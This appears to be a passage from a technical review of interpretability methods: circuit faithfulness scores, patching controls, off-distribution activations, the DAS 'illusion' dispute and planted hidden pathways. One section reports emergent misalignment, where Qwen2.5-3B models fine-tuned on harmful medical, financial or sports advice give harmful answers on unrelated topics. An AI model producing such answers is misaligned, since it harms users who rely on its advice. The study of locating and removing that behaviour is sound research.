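*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared the methods of seven earlier patching studies and found that no two were the same. The studies differed in what they replaced (whole components, edges or paths), what they replaced it with, and which token positions they patched. Some corrupted everything outside the circuit in a clean run, while others restored the circuit in a corrupted run.

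Miller and colleagues then changed these settings one by one for the name circuit:

| Change to the test | Effect on the faithfulness score |
|---|---|
| Replace edges instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use activations from single corrupted sentences instead of averages | Lower |
| Replace activations at every token position, not only those outside the circuit | Lower |
| Use only sentences that open "John and Mary" instead of "Mary and John" | Higher |
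| Average over more three-name sentences | Higher |

Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit made of edges at particular token positions, so the closest test of it is to replace edges at those positions. The median score in that test was well over 100%. A blog version of the study, also called *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, adds that averages over only about four sentences reproduce the 87%. It suggests that this happens because averages over so few sentences still favour particular wrong names.

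Some of these choices have a right answer. Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit made of edges by replacing edges, and testing a circuit defined at certain positions by treating each position separately. Other choices change what the test measures. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its edges carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Setting this edge to zero removes information the model needs, but replacing it with its value from a corrupted input changes nothing.

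Whether the edge belongs in the circuit therefore depends on whether tracking position counts as part of the task. Conmy and colleagues had included it in the reference circuit for this model, although they were testing search methods that use corrupted inputs. The earlier errors came from a mismatch between the search methods and the reference circuits. When Miller and colleagues removed such edges from the reference circuits and made all three methods work on edges, every method recovered the circuits perfectly.

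### Errors that cancel

The 87% is a ratio of two averages, which can hide large errors on individual prompts. Here is an example with invented logit differences:

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Corrupted run | Circuit as share of full model | Size of circuit's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | −3 | 200% | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | −5 | 40% | 3 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | −4 | 120% | 3 |

Averaging the logit differences before dividing gives 4 / 4, a perfect score of 100%. Averaging the percentages for each prompt gives 120%. But the circuit's logit difference is off by 3 on both prompts, too high on one and too low on the other.

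Miller and colleagues found both problems in the name circuit. Averaging the percentages gave a much higher score than Wang and colleagues' method. Scores also varied widely between prompts, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers were in the tens of thousands of percent. Such outliers can occur when the full model gives the two names nearly equal logits. If its logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the score is 20,000%.

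### The average unexplained effect

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues avoid this kind of cancellation by comparing outputs prompt by prompt and averaging afterwards. With G for the full model and G_H for the model with clean input only on the hypothesis's paths, as before, the average unexplained effect is

AUE = E[ δ( G(x_clean), G_H(x_clean, x_corrupted) ) ]

where E is the average over pairs of prompts and δ is a distance that can't be negative, such as an absolute difference or the KL divergence. To put this on a common scale, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues divide it by the average total effect, the same distance when every path gets the corrupted input:

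ATE = E[ δ( G(x_clean), G(x_corrupted) ) ]

proportion explained = 1 − AUE / ATE

In the invented example, the average unexplained effect is 3. The corrupted run differs from the full model by 6 on the first prompt and 10 on the second, so the average total effect is 8. The proportion explained is therefore 1 − 3/8, or 62.5%, whereas the same circuit looked perfect when the averaging came first.

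A score of 100% means the hypothesis reproduces the model's output on every prompt. A score of 0% means it does no better than the claim that none of the paths matter, and a worse hypothesis can score below zero. A poor hypothesis can still score well if the denominator is large. If the corrupted runs were 30 away from the full model instead of 8, the same error of 3 would give 90%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn that this can happen with models that are usually right and confident, because a corrupted input then makes the loss very high.

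### Refining a hypothesis about induction heads

They used this score to test the simplest explanation of induction heads. In this explanation, when a text has the pattern A B … A, a previous-token head marks B as the token that follows A. At the second A, the induction head uses that mark to attend to B and copies it.

The test model had two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP layers. Head 0.0 looked like a previous-token head, and heads 1.5 and 1.6 looked like induction heads. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues ran the model on 100,000 passages of web text and measured the change in loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. They corrupted only paths through the two induction heads, so a score of 0% here means the hypothesis does no better than corrupting everything those two heads read.

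| Stage | What the induction heads may read from the clean text | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Query: the second A. Key: the output of head 0.0. Value: B | 28.2% |
| 2 | The same tokens, but also through the other first-layer heads | 48.6% |
| 3 | Three recent tokens, instead of one, for the query and key | 55.2% |
| 4 | For head 1.5, also B itself as part of the key | 73.5% |

The simplest explanation accounted for less than half of the effect. When its claims about the query, key and value were tested separately, they explained 48.7%, 53.3% and 64.1% of the effect, so none of the three was accurate.

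For the second stage, the researchers saw in the attention patterns that several first-layer heads attend partly to their own position. The output of such a head is then mostly a transformed copy of the current token, which an induction head could read as well as the token itself. Adding these routes raised the query's score to 72.6% and the value's to 86.2%. The key's score hardly rose, reaching 55.8%, which suggested that the key also depends on tokens further back. Head 0.6 attends to several recent tokens, which could help the model match a longer pattern, A₁ A₂ B … A₁ A₂. Allowing for three tokens brought the total to 55.2%.

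#### Attribution on a single text

At this point, the hypothesis contained every route the researchers expected induction to use. To find out what was missing, they took single passages and calculated for each token

E[ loss under the hypothesis − loss of the full model ]

averaged over many corrupted inputs. This keeps the sign of the difference, so a positive value marks a token that the full model predicts better.

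In one passage, an article about the musician Jon Batiste, the loss under the hypothesis tended to be higher on tokens such as "Bat" and "Newport" when they had already appeared in the text. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues proposed that head 1.5 also does what they call parroting, which raises the probability of earlier tokens that are generally likely to recur, whether or not the words before them match. Parroting depends on the identity of the earlier token, so they added to the hypothesis the routes by which that token could affect the head's key. The proportion explained rose to 73.5%.

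The sign of the difference in loss was also useful where the article mentions the Newport Folk Festival and then the Newport Jazz Festival. After the second "Newport", the full model predicts "Folk", as an induction head would. The version restricted to the hypothesis is worse at induction, so it has a lower loss on "Jazz". An absolute difference would have shown only that the two losses differ, not which was lower.

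Before adding the last routes, the researchers also tested the hypothesis on two selected sets of tokens. It left 24% of the effect unexplained on tokens where induction helps, and 54% on tokens where copying an earlier token helps for any reason. This supports the idea that the missing part was a different kind of copying. The rise to 73.5% is weaker evidence on its own, because a hypothesis that includes every path scores 100% by definition. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore prefer to compare hypotheses with the same number of paths.

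### Sufficient but incomplete

A low unexplained effect shows that the chosen paths are enough to reproduce the output, but not that the model uses nothing else. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a behaviour decided by majority vote among identical components. With five components, a hypothesis that includes any three has an unexplained effect of zero, because three clean votes always outweigh two corrupted ones. The hypothesis still omits two components that do the same work in the full model as the three it includes.

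This circuit would fail the completeness criterion. With one of its three voters switched off, it has two clean votes against three corrupted ones and gets the wrong answer. The full model still gets the right answer with the same voter switched off, by four votes to one.

Small sets of heads can score very well on this measure. In GPT-2 small, for prompts such as "The organization estimates that [N]-", paths through two of the 144 heads recovered 72.8% of the effect, and paths through eight recovered 98.0%. These results alone don't show how many of the other 136 heads perform a similar function.

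### Different circuits for the same task

If several sets of components are each sufficient, a search may return any of them. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls this circuit non-uniqueness, which it defines as two different circuits both matching the full model's performance on a task to within a chosen tolerance. The non-uniqueness is strong if the two circuits also have little overlap, measured as the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 edges each, with 50 in common, have an overlap of 50/150, or 0.33.

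Because circuits are not unique, a difference between two circuits might reflect two mechanisms or only two runs of the search. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), small changes to the data or settings can produce very different circuits, and fast gradient-based methods add further noise.

#### Common and rare words

In "Many Circuits, One Mechanism", Bayat Makou and colleagues used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters to test whether such differences are meaningful. Each prompt had five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five words again. The model had to continue with the target word. In the corrupted prompts, other random words replaced the repeated ones.

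All five word sets used the same task. Four drew their words from different frequency bands, from rare to very common in the training data, and the fifth sampled words according to their frequency. Running ACDC three times for each set and model gave 75 circuits.

The circuits seemed to depend on word frequency. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were bigger, and in all five models, two circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands. In the largest model, the overlap was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands, a statistically reliable difference.

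However, the circuits were largely interchangeable in use. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the edges found in all five conditions and added the edges found in only one. If these extra edges were specialized for rare words, they should have helped mostly with rare words. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the others. Across models, the benefit to other bands was 81% to 97% of the benefit to their own.

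A small advantage of 0.016 to 0.029 remained on the original band. It was statistically significant when the researchers used corrupted activations, but not when they used averages, and it shrank to at most 0.012 when they used zeros. Using zeros also reduced the larger models to near chance, so that test could have missed a real difference. The researchers concluded that there was no reliable evidence of separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

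Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in the four models above 70 million parameters, but edges found in all five recovered only 14% to 71%, with the lowest figure in the largest model. Larger models probably have more interchangeable routes, so fewer edges appear in all five conditions.

Repeated runs on the same band also produced different circuits. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three runs, yet each circuit worked about equally well on the data from the other runs. Bayat Makou and colleagues advise running the search at least three times and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. Following this advice takes a lot of computation, since the 75 circuits took about 736 hours of GPU time.

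*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses a similar rule for prompts. It finds a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts, keeps the components that appear in a chosen share of those circuits, and tests the resulting circuit on 200 other prompts.

#### Keeping edges or keeping components

Source-level evaluation can hide these differences between circuits because it keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges in the circuit.

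The earlier toy network without the cap (A = 2x, B = 3A + x, y = A + B + x) shows the difference. Suppose the proposed circuit is the chain x→A→B→y, which has three of the six edges. The clean input is 1 and the corrupted input is 0. With only those three edges clean, A is 2, B is 6 and y is 6, compared with 10 in the full model. Source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of x, A and B clean, because each of them has an outgoing edge in the circuit. This makes all six edges clean, so y is 10, the same as in the full model.

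Bayat Makou and colleagues measured this inflation on the edges found in all five conditions. In the largest model, keeping only these edges gave an accuracy of 12%. Keeping all the outgoing edges of the same components raised it by 85 percentage points. The smallest inflation was 22 points, in the 70-million-parameter model.

They recommend treating source-level scores as an upper bound, which fits the accuracy results on this copying task. But Miller and colleagues found the reverse for the name circuit, where replacing edges gave higher scores than replacing whole heads. They measured logit difference, which can rise when the test removes edges that work against the right answer, so keeping more of the model doesn't always raise the score.

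#### A case with two real mechanisms

A study that finds no functional difference needs to show that its method could have detected one. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first token of the prompt indicated which one to follow. One rule was to find an earlier occurrence of the last word and copy the word after it. The other was to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table memorised in training.

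Seven of the ten models learned both rules. Before searching for circuits, the researchers checked whether the rules used different parts of the model. In six of the seven, switching off the attention heads in the layers after the first damaged copying but not memory, and switching off the MLPs in those layers did the opposite.

They then applied the same pipeline to these six models:

| Comparison | Overlap of edges | Accuracy of one circuit on the other's data |
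|---|---|---|
| Two runs, same rule | 0.789 | About 1.00 |
| Different rules | 0.211 | 0.577 |

The scoring compares the two rules' answers, so guessing would give about 0.5. Edges specific to one rule did not help on the other, so the method can detect separate mechanisms when they are this distinct. A partial difference within a large pretrained model would be harder to find. The study also treated each edge as the same at every token position, so it could have missed two bands using one edge at different positions.

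In a smaller repeat on subject–verb agreement, circuits found with different words again worked well on each other's data. Circuits did significantly better on their own band in only one of the five models, by 0.019. Rarer words did not tend to produce larger circuits this time.

### Controls in recent studies

A faithfulness score is easier to interpret next to the score of something that should fail. Several studies from 2026 include such comparisons.

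#### Random heads from the same layers

A proposed circuit outperforms random sets of heads, like those in Oh and Demberg's test, especially easily if the random heads come from layers that hardly affect the behaviour. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) therefore used random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the set they were testing. They studied three versions of Qwen2.5-3B that had been fine-tuned on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations, and then gave harmful answers on unrelated topics. For each version, they picked five heads and replaced those heads' outputs with the original model's.

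| Fine-tuned on | Harmful answers, unedited | Five selected heads replaced | Random heads replaced (average of ten sets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

In the medical model, replacing the selected heads lowered the rate by 16 points, but replacing random heads from the same layers lowered it by 5.4, so about a third of the apparent effect was not specific to the selected heads. In the other two models, replacing random heads did not reduce the rate.

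Haseeb and Tahir chose the heads using 50 prompts and measured these rates on nine others. Testing on separate prompts guards against choosing heads that happen to suit one sample, but nine is very few. For the medical model, the 95% interval for the advantage over random heads is 1.7 to 20.2 points. As a further control, they made the same replacement in a model fine-tuned on harmless medical advice, and its preference between harmful and harmless answers hardly changed.

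#### Mismatched donors

A patch might restore a behaviour simply because the patched activations contain the answer. Researchers can test this by changing the prompt that the activations come from. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) studied models that infer a rule from examples made of arbitrary words. The third word repeats the first under one rule (ABA) and the second under the other (ABB).

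Given the words A and B but no examples, Gemma 2-2B followed the ABA rule 1% of the time. Patching 16 of its 208 heads from a prompt with ten ABA examples raised this to 56%, while patching random heads outside the circuit gave less than 1%. Patching the same 16 heads from a prompt with ABB examples made the model follow the ABB rule and answer B instead.

The heads thought to carry the rule might instead have carried the particular words. To test this, Wessel patched them from prompts that used the same rule with entirely different words. In Llama 3.1-8B, accuracy on ABA was 36%, compared with 39% when the words matched, so these heads seem to carry the rule almost independently of the words. In Gemma, the mismatched prompts gave 73% of the improvement, so its heads seem to carry some information about the words too.

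#### Held-out prompts and repeated searches

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) combined several controls in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*. They looked for the circuit that makes a model predict a person after "The victim was examined by the" but a thing or event after "The victim was blinded by the". In each of four models, they used 500 pairs of prompts to find a circuit and the remaining pairs to test it.

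Random sets of equally many edges scored 86 to 94 points lower than each circuit at the size where it first reached 85% faithfulness. Removing the 20 highest-ranked edges from the full model brought faithfulness below 0.1, while removing other groups of 20 did much less damage. Punzo and colleagues also deleted the whole circuit and searched the rest of the model again. They found no strong backup, which is some evidence that the circuit is complete as well as sufficient.

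Punzo and colleagues ran three searches with different samples and found circuits with an overlap of 0.8 to 1.0, much more consistent than the ACDC circuits for copying words. They used a gradient-based method and a different task, so it is unclear which of these made the circuits more consistent. Their held-out prompts used the same sentence template as the discovery prompts, and they kept only pairs that the full model got right. The test can therefore reveal a circuit that fits only the sampled sentences, but not one that depends on the template.

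## How does distribution shift mislead patching?

Patching results can mislead when an experiment takes the model outside its usual conditions. A patch may produce an off-distribution activation, an internal state that no ordinary prompt produces, and the model's response may then be poor evidence of how it normally works. The prompts can also be too narrow. Researchers usually find a circuit on sentences built from a few templates, and the circuit may not match the model on other sentences. These problems need separate checks, because a patch can produce ordinary activations even when the prompts are too narrow.

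### How two ordinary runs make an unusual state

Suppose the states that a layer reaches for one kind of input fill a disc of radius r around a centre c. A researcher builds a patched state from the first coordinate of one state and the second coordinate of another. If the first state is c + (r, 0), at the right-hand edge, and the second is c + (0, r), at the top, the patched state is c + (r, r). Its distance from the centre is

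√(r² + r²) = √2 · r ≈ 1.41r

so it lies well outside the disc, although both of its coordinates came from ordinary runs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, use this example to prove that patching some coordinates and not others will eventually leave the natural range. They extend the proof to every shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. In such a box, any permitted value of one coordinate can occur with any permitted value of the other.

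Path patching creates such combinations on purpose. In the earlier toy network, B takes both A and x as inputs, and A equals 2x on every ordinary input. Path patching from A to B gives B the values A = 0 and x = 1, which no input can produce. This mismatch is necessary because we can only measure A's separate influence on B by changing A while keeping x fixed. In a language model, the receiver might get a signal that "Mary" is the repeated name while the rest of its input comes from a sentence that repeats "John".

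Patching a component's whole output has a milder version of the same problem. The inserted output is natural by itself, but later components process it together with outputs from the other run. *Whose Effect Is It?* gives an example in which Pythia-410m had to judge whether a film review was positive. The researchers replaced the whole residual stream at the review's adjective and verb with the states from a review of the opposite sentiment. At two layers, this moved the output 120% and 122% as far as replacing the entire review did, so the mixture took the output beyond what either review produces alone.

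Replacing every position of a layer at once avoids the mixture if the two prompts line up token by token. But the effect is then always 100%, so the experiment can't locate anything.

Off-distribution states are also common in practice. Grant and colleagues compared patched with natural states for three popular methods, including one that adds the average difference between two classes of input. In each case, the patched states lay further from the natural ones than natural states lay from each other. (Gaussian noise is a cruder source of the same problem, and replacing tokens avoids it only at the input.)

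### When an unusual state matters

Some unusual states don't cause problems. Suppose the next layer's output depends only on the sum of two activations, h₁ + h₂. Changing them from (1, 1) to (4, −2) may take them far outside their usual range, but their sum is still 2. The changes that don't affect a layer's output form its null space, and Grant and colleagues call this kind of divergence harmless for most claims about what the layer does.

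They call divergence pernicious when it activates a route that the model doesn't normally use. Their example is a small network with three hidden units, each of which outputs zero if its input is negative. The network assigns an input to class A if the three outputs sum to more than zero, and to class B otherwise. The patch takes a class B state and adds the average difference between the class A and class B states.

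| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |
| A, second input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, first input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, second input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, first input, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A |
| B, second input, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |

Both patches change the predicted class, but for the first input the whole change comes from unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. A researcher who looked only at the predicted class would wrongly conclude that the patch had supplied what the network normally uses to recognise class A. When Grant and colleagues moved the patched state to the nearest mixture of natural class A states, unit 3 became inactive and the class no longer changed.

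A patch can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a third class, C, and an extra number that stands for the rest of the context. When this number was below 0.75, the network still classified the first patched input as A. Between 0.75 and 1, it classified the input as C, although it would not classify any natural state as C at those values. An experiment that only used values below 0.75 would have missed this.

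If the claim is only that adding the difference can turn B into A, unit 3 is as valid a route as any other. But the first patched input also supports the false claim that the network normally distinguishes A from B this way.

### Patching one direction

Most of the patches described so far replace a component's whole output. But a single output may hold several kinds of information, each along its own direction, so some researchers replace only one direction. To patch from prompt A into prompt B along a direction v of length 1, they compute

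patched = act(B) + (v·act(A) − v·act(B)) v

which gives B's activation the value that A's has along v and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. The usual way to find v is distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to look for the direction whose patch best produces a chosen output. Such a search can settle on any direction that works, whether or not the model ever uses it.

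Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this goes wrong in a network with three hidden values:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The output always equals x, and only h₃ carries the signal. The value h₁ varies with the input, but the output ignores it. The value h₂ could affect the output, but is always zero. Here are the results of patching from x = 5 into x = 1:

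| What the patch replaces | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h₃ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| All of h₁ and h₂ | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The last patch works as well as patching h₃, but it changes only h₁ and h₂, which play no part in the normal computation. The patch uses the difference in h₁ between the inputs to change h₂, which then changes the output. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Replacing h₁ and h₂ completely has no effect, so whole-activation patching would not have produced the illusion.

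Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small's name task. Wang and colleagues had found that MLP layer 8 contributes almost nothing to this task, though it sits between the S-inhibition heads, which signal the position of the name to avoid, and the name movers. Makelov and colleagues trained one DAS direction in that layer's neurons and another in the residual stream just after it, each to swap the position signal. They measured the fraction by which each patch lowered the logit difference.

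| What the patch replaces at the final token | In MLP layer 8 | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction, minus its null-space part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the residual stream, the learned direction keeps most of its effect without its null-space part, which later weights map to zero. Patching the whole activation there also works. In the MLP layer, the direction's effect depends mostly on its null-space part, and patching the whole layer slightly favors the right answer. Makelov and colleagues expect similar directions in most MLP layers that lie between two communicating components. GPT-2 small's MLP layers have plenty of room for them, because each layer maps 3,072 neurons to 768 numbers and so maps at least 2,304 dimensions to zero.

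### The dispute over the illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". In their view, activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore, and a patch that exploits this reveals a fact about how the network represents information. They also argue that the test for illusions wrongly rejects good directions. In the toy network, removing the null-space part of h₃'s own direction, (0, 0, 1), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the one direction that everyone considers genuine fails the test.

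That figure depends on leaving the shortened vector at its new length. Makelov and colleagues patch along the line that the remainder spans, so they rescale it to length 1, and the output is then 5. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the problem worse, but here it makes the problem smaller. Their objection still partly holds, because the illusory direction also gives 5 with rescaling. Without rescaling it gives 2.6, a better result than the genuine direction gives. The test can't separate the two directions in this network with or without rescaling, because the output depends on only one direction of the hidden layer.

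Wu and colleagues next object that the effect in GPT-2 is small. Patching the MLP direction changed which name the model preferred in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything. They point out that a patch can halve a logit difference without mattering much, as when a probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2 small's average logit difference on this task is about 3.5, so a 46.7% drop is roughly 1.6, which is not negligible. Makelov and colleagues chose to measure the percentage change in logit difference because several components often share a signal, and three with this effect would together change the answer.

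Wu and colleagues are more persuasive about a second experiment, on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may simply write the desired answer, and it would probably fail on any other fact.

The two groups disagree more about what to call the result than about GPT-2 itself. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, patching along their learned direction changed the answer in 4% of cases in the MLP layer and 70% in the residual stream. Neither group thinks that MLP layer 8 carries the position signal. But a researcher who saw only the 46.7% figure for logit difference might well have thought so, and most patching studies report logit differences.

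### When a part exceeds the whole

In the residual stream, too, the learned direction scored higher than the whole activation that contains it (140.7% against 123.6%). *Whose Effect Is It?* explains that if the later computation is close to linear, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

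Suppose the two prompts differ by (1, 0) at some site, and the output is the sum of the two coordinates. Patching the whole activation has an effect of 1. Patching along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) has an effect of 1.21, and patching along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.21. If the output is instead the second coordinate alone, patching the whole activation has no effect, but patching along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1) has an effect of 0.5, which is the illusion described earlier.

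The researchers compared learned directions with whole-state patches at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region in six small models. The learned direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 combinations, the learned direction changed the output but whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even when the researchers also patched a second region. These effects were mostly small, and their median was 4% of the effect of switching the whole prompt.

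Much of the excess comes from how DAS is trained. Its usual objective rewards a higher probability of the chosen answer even after the patch has done as much as the real prompt would. At the last state before the output, DAS typically had 1.6 to 3 times the effect of switching the whole prompt, depending on the model. When the researchers changed only the objective, so that it rewarded matching the effect of switching the prompt, the median gap was 3%.

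One safeguard that takes little compute is to also patch the whole activation at the same site and report both effects. If patching the learned direction has a large effect and patching the whole activation has none, the direction's effect is poor evidence that the model uses that site.

### Planting hidden pathways

In a real model, nobody knows which patches succeed through the right mechanism, so Liu and Chen added wrong mechanisms that they could switch off. They chose directions in the input to a later MLP layer, recorded the highest value that each reached on any of their prompts, and added units that activate only above that value. The units stay inactive on all the prompts, so the model behaves as before, but a patch that pushes the state far enough can activate them. If a patch produces the desired answer with the units in place but loses it when they are switched off, it succeeded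 through the wrong mechanism.

They did this in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 1,405,500 interventions in all. The tasks were subject–verb agreement ("The keys near the cabinet" should continue with "are") and pronouns ("The king from Paris said that" should continue with "he"). Some pathways were new units, and others drove either one or 64 existing neurons. The hardest kind to detect spread its influence over 128 existing neurons and kept each one within its normal range, so only their combination was unusual.

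Liu and Chen then tested whether detectors could tell wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. The scores below are AUROCs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The ranges cover all models and tasks.

| Detector | Pathways with neurons out of range | In-range pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural state at the patched site | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance at the patched site | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
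| Clamping later neurons to natural ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Clamping after projection onto nearby natural states | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

#### Why distance fails

Measuring how far a patched state lies from natural ones was often worse than guessing at separating wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. On the pronoun task, the nearest-neighbour score was below 0.5 for every model, so the wrong-mechanism successes tended to lie closer to natural states than the genuine ones did. Liu and Chen suggest that a hidden pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, while a genuine success often needs a larger change. Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much natural states vary in each direction, did well in some settings and badly in others.

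This is a problem for automatic warnings based on distance. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a software library for studying reward models, the models that score answers during training. The library flags patched states with a large Mahalanobis distance and labels them harmless if the patch has a small effect and pernicious if it has a large one. But a patch that works through the model's normal mechanism also has a large effect, so this rule would label some of the best results pernicious too.

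#### Testing what happens downstream

Clamping works better because it tests whether the decision depends on unusual activity. Liu and Chen record the range of each later MLP neuron on natural prompts that lead to the same answer. They rerun the patched model with every neuron held within its range, and calculate

score = fall in the decision's margin / typical margin on natural prompts

with any negative fall counted as zero. If a patched logit difference of 3.0 drops to 0.5 under clamping, and the typical margin is 2.5, the score is 2.5 / 2.5 = 1. Divergence that later layers ignore scores zero, however large it is.

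Clamping single neurons can't reliably detect a pathway in which every neuron looks normal. First projecting the activity onto nearby natural states helped in most of the larger models, but it was no better than guessing for pronouns in Qwen2.5-7B. Liu and Chen regard this case as unsolved.

Tests with the planted pathways also confirmed the worry about learned directions. On the pronoun task, when DAS trained on a model with pathways of the first three kinds, 81% to 100% of its successes depended mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2 small, penalizing unusual downstream activity cut this share from nearly 100% to under 5%, but also slightly lowered the success rate.

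### How common is the problem in unmodified models?

Liu and Chen also applied the clamping test to the unmodified models, because planted pathways can't show how often real models have hidden ones. They counted successful patches with a score above 1. No successful whole-activation patch scored above 1 in any model or task. For the other standard methods, including ordinary DAS, the rate was at most 0.8%.

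They also excluded the directions in which the state varies most and the direction that DAS normally finds, so that DAS would search where it was least likely to find the real signal. In Pythia-6.9B, with one main direction of variation excluded, the search still succeeded 2,232 times, and no success had a score above 1. The signal in that model probably spans more directions than they excluded.

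In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, about 30% of the restricted successes on subject–verb agreement scored above 1 (49 of 154 with one direction of variation excluded, and 47 of 155 with four), as did 12% to 14% on pronouns. All of these cases came from patches at the final token and relied on normally active neurons driven beyond their usual range. Liu and Chen call them candidates, because an unmodified model has no switch for turning off a suspected pathway. Compensation by later layers could also inflate the scores.

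The low rates are reassuring only about failures in which single neurons leave their range. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes of this kind, but at most 2.6% of those in which every neuron stayed within its range. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the final token, so it would miss a hidden route through attention.

The result for whole-activation patches also does not carry over to path patching. Liu and Chen replaced the entire residual stream at one token with a state that is natural for that token. A path patch changes one head's contribution and leaves the rest unchanged, so the receiver's input is a sum that may never occur naturally.

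### A negative score with two readings

A mismatch between clean and corrupted inputs can also make a useful component look harmful. Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a small transformer that classifies jets (sprays of particles from a collision) by whether they came from a top quark. Switching off head L1H3 lowered the logit difference on top-quark jets by 1.47, almost the largest drop for any head. Yet patching the head's clean output into a corrupted run gave a score of −2.48. Three other heads in their circuit also had negative scores.

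Rai and Ganguly think L1H3's clean output is meaningful only alongside the clean outputs of earlier heads, and conflicts with a run in which everything else is corrupted. The usual interpretation is that the head works against the right answer. But when they ran the model with only a few heads active, adding L1H3 to four others raised the AUROC from 0.909 to 0.947, the largest gain from any head after the first. That gain is hard to explain if the head is simply harmful.

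The score supports neither reading very well. The average logit difference was 0.021 on clean inputs and 0.089 on corrupted ones, so the formula divides by −0.068. A score of −2.48 is a rise of only 0.17 in the logit difference. It is negative only because the corrupted jets looked slightly more like top-quark jets than the clean ones. Rai and Ganguly got the same signs with a second way of corrupting the jets, but the gap between the clean and corrupted averages was even smaller. Their description doesn't mention freezing any heads, so later heads could respond to the patch.

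A more direct test would restore L1H3 together with the earlier heads whose outputs it uses. If restoring them together moves the output towards its clean value, but restoring L1H3 alone moves it away, a mismatch is the better explanation.

### Circuits on other prompts

Whether a state counts as unusual depends on the prompts used to define the normal range. Liu and Chen estimated their natural ranges from the same templates that they patched, but a neuron that is inactive on sentences about keys and cabinets may be active on other text. A narrow set of prompts can therefore make a normal state look unusual, and can also hide what the model does on other inputs.

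When a prompt changes, the model may fail, or the circuit may fail to match the model. Wang and colleagues found a case where the model fails. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before "John gave a bottle of milk to", so that both names occurred twice. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences. The circuit may explain this, because it finds the right name by detecting which one is repeated, and here both are. The model's worse performance on these prompts is therefore evidence for the circuit.

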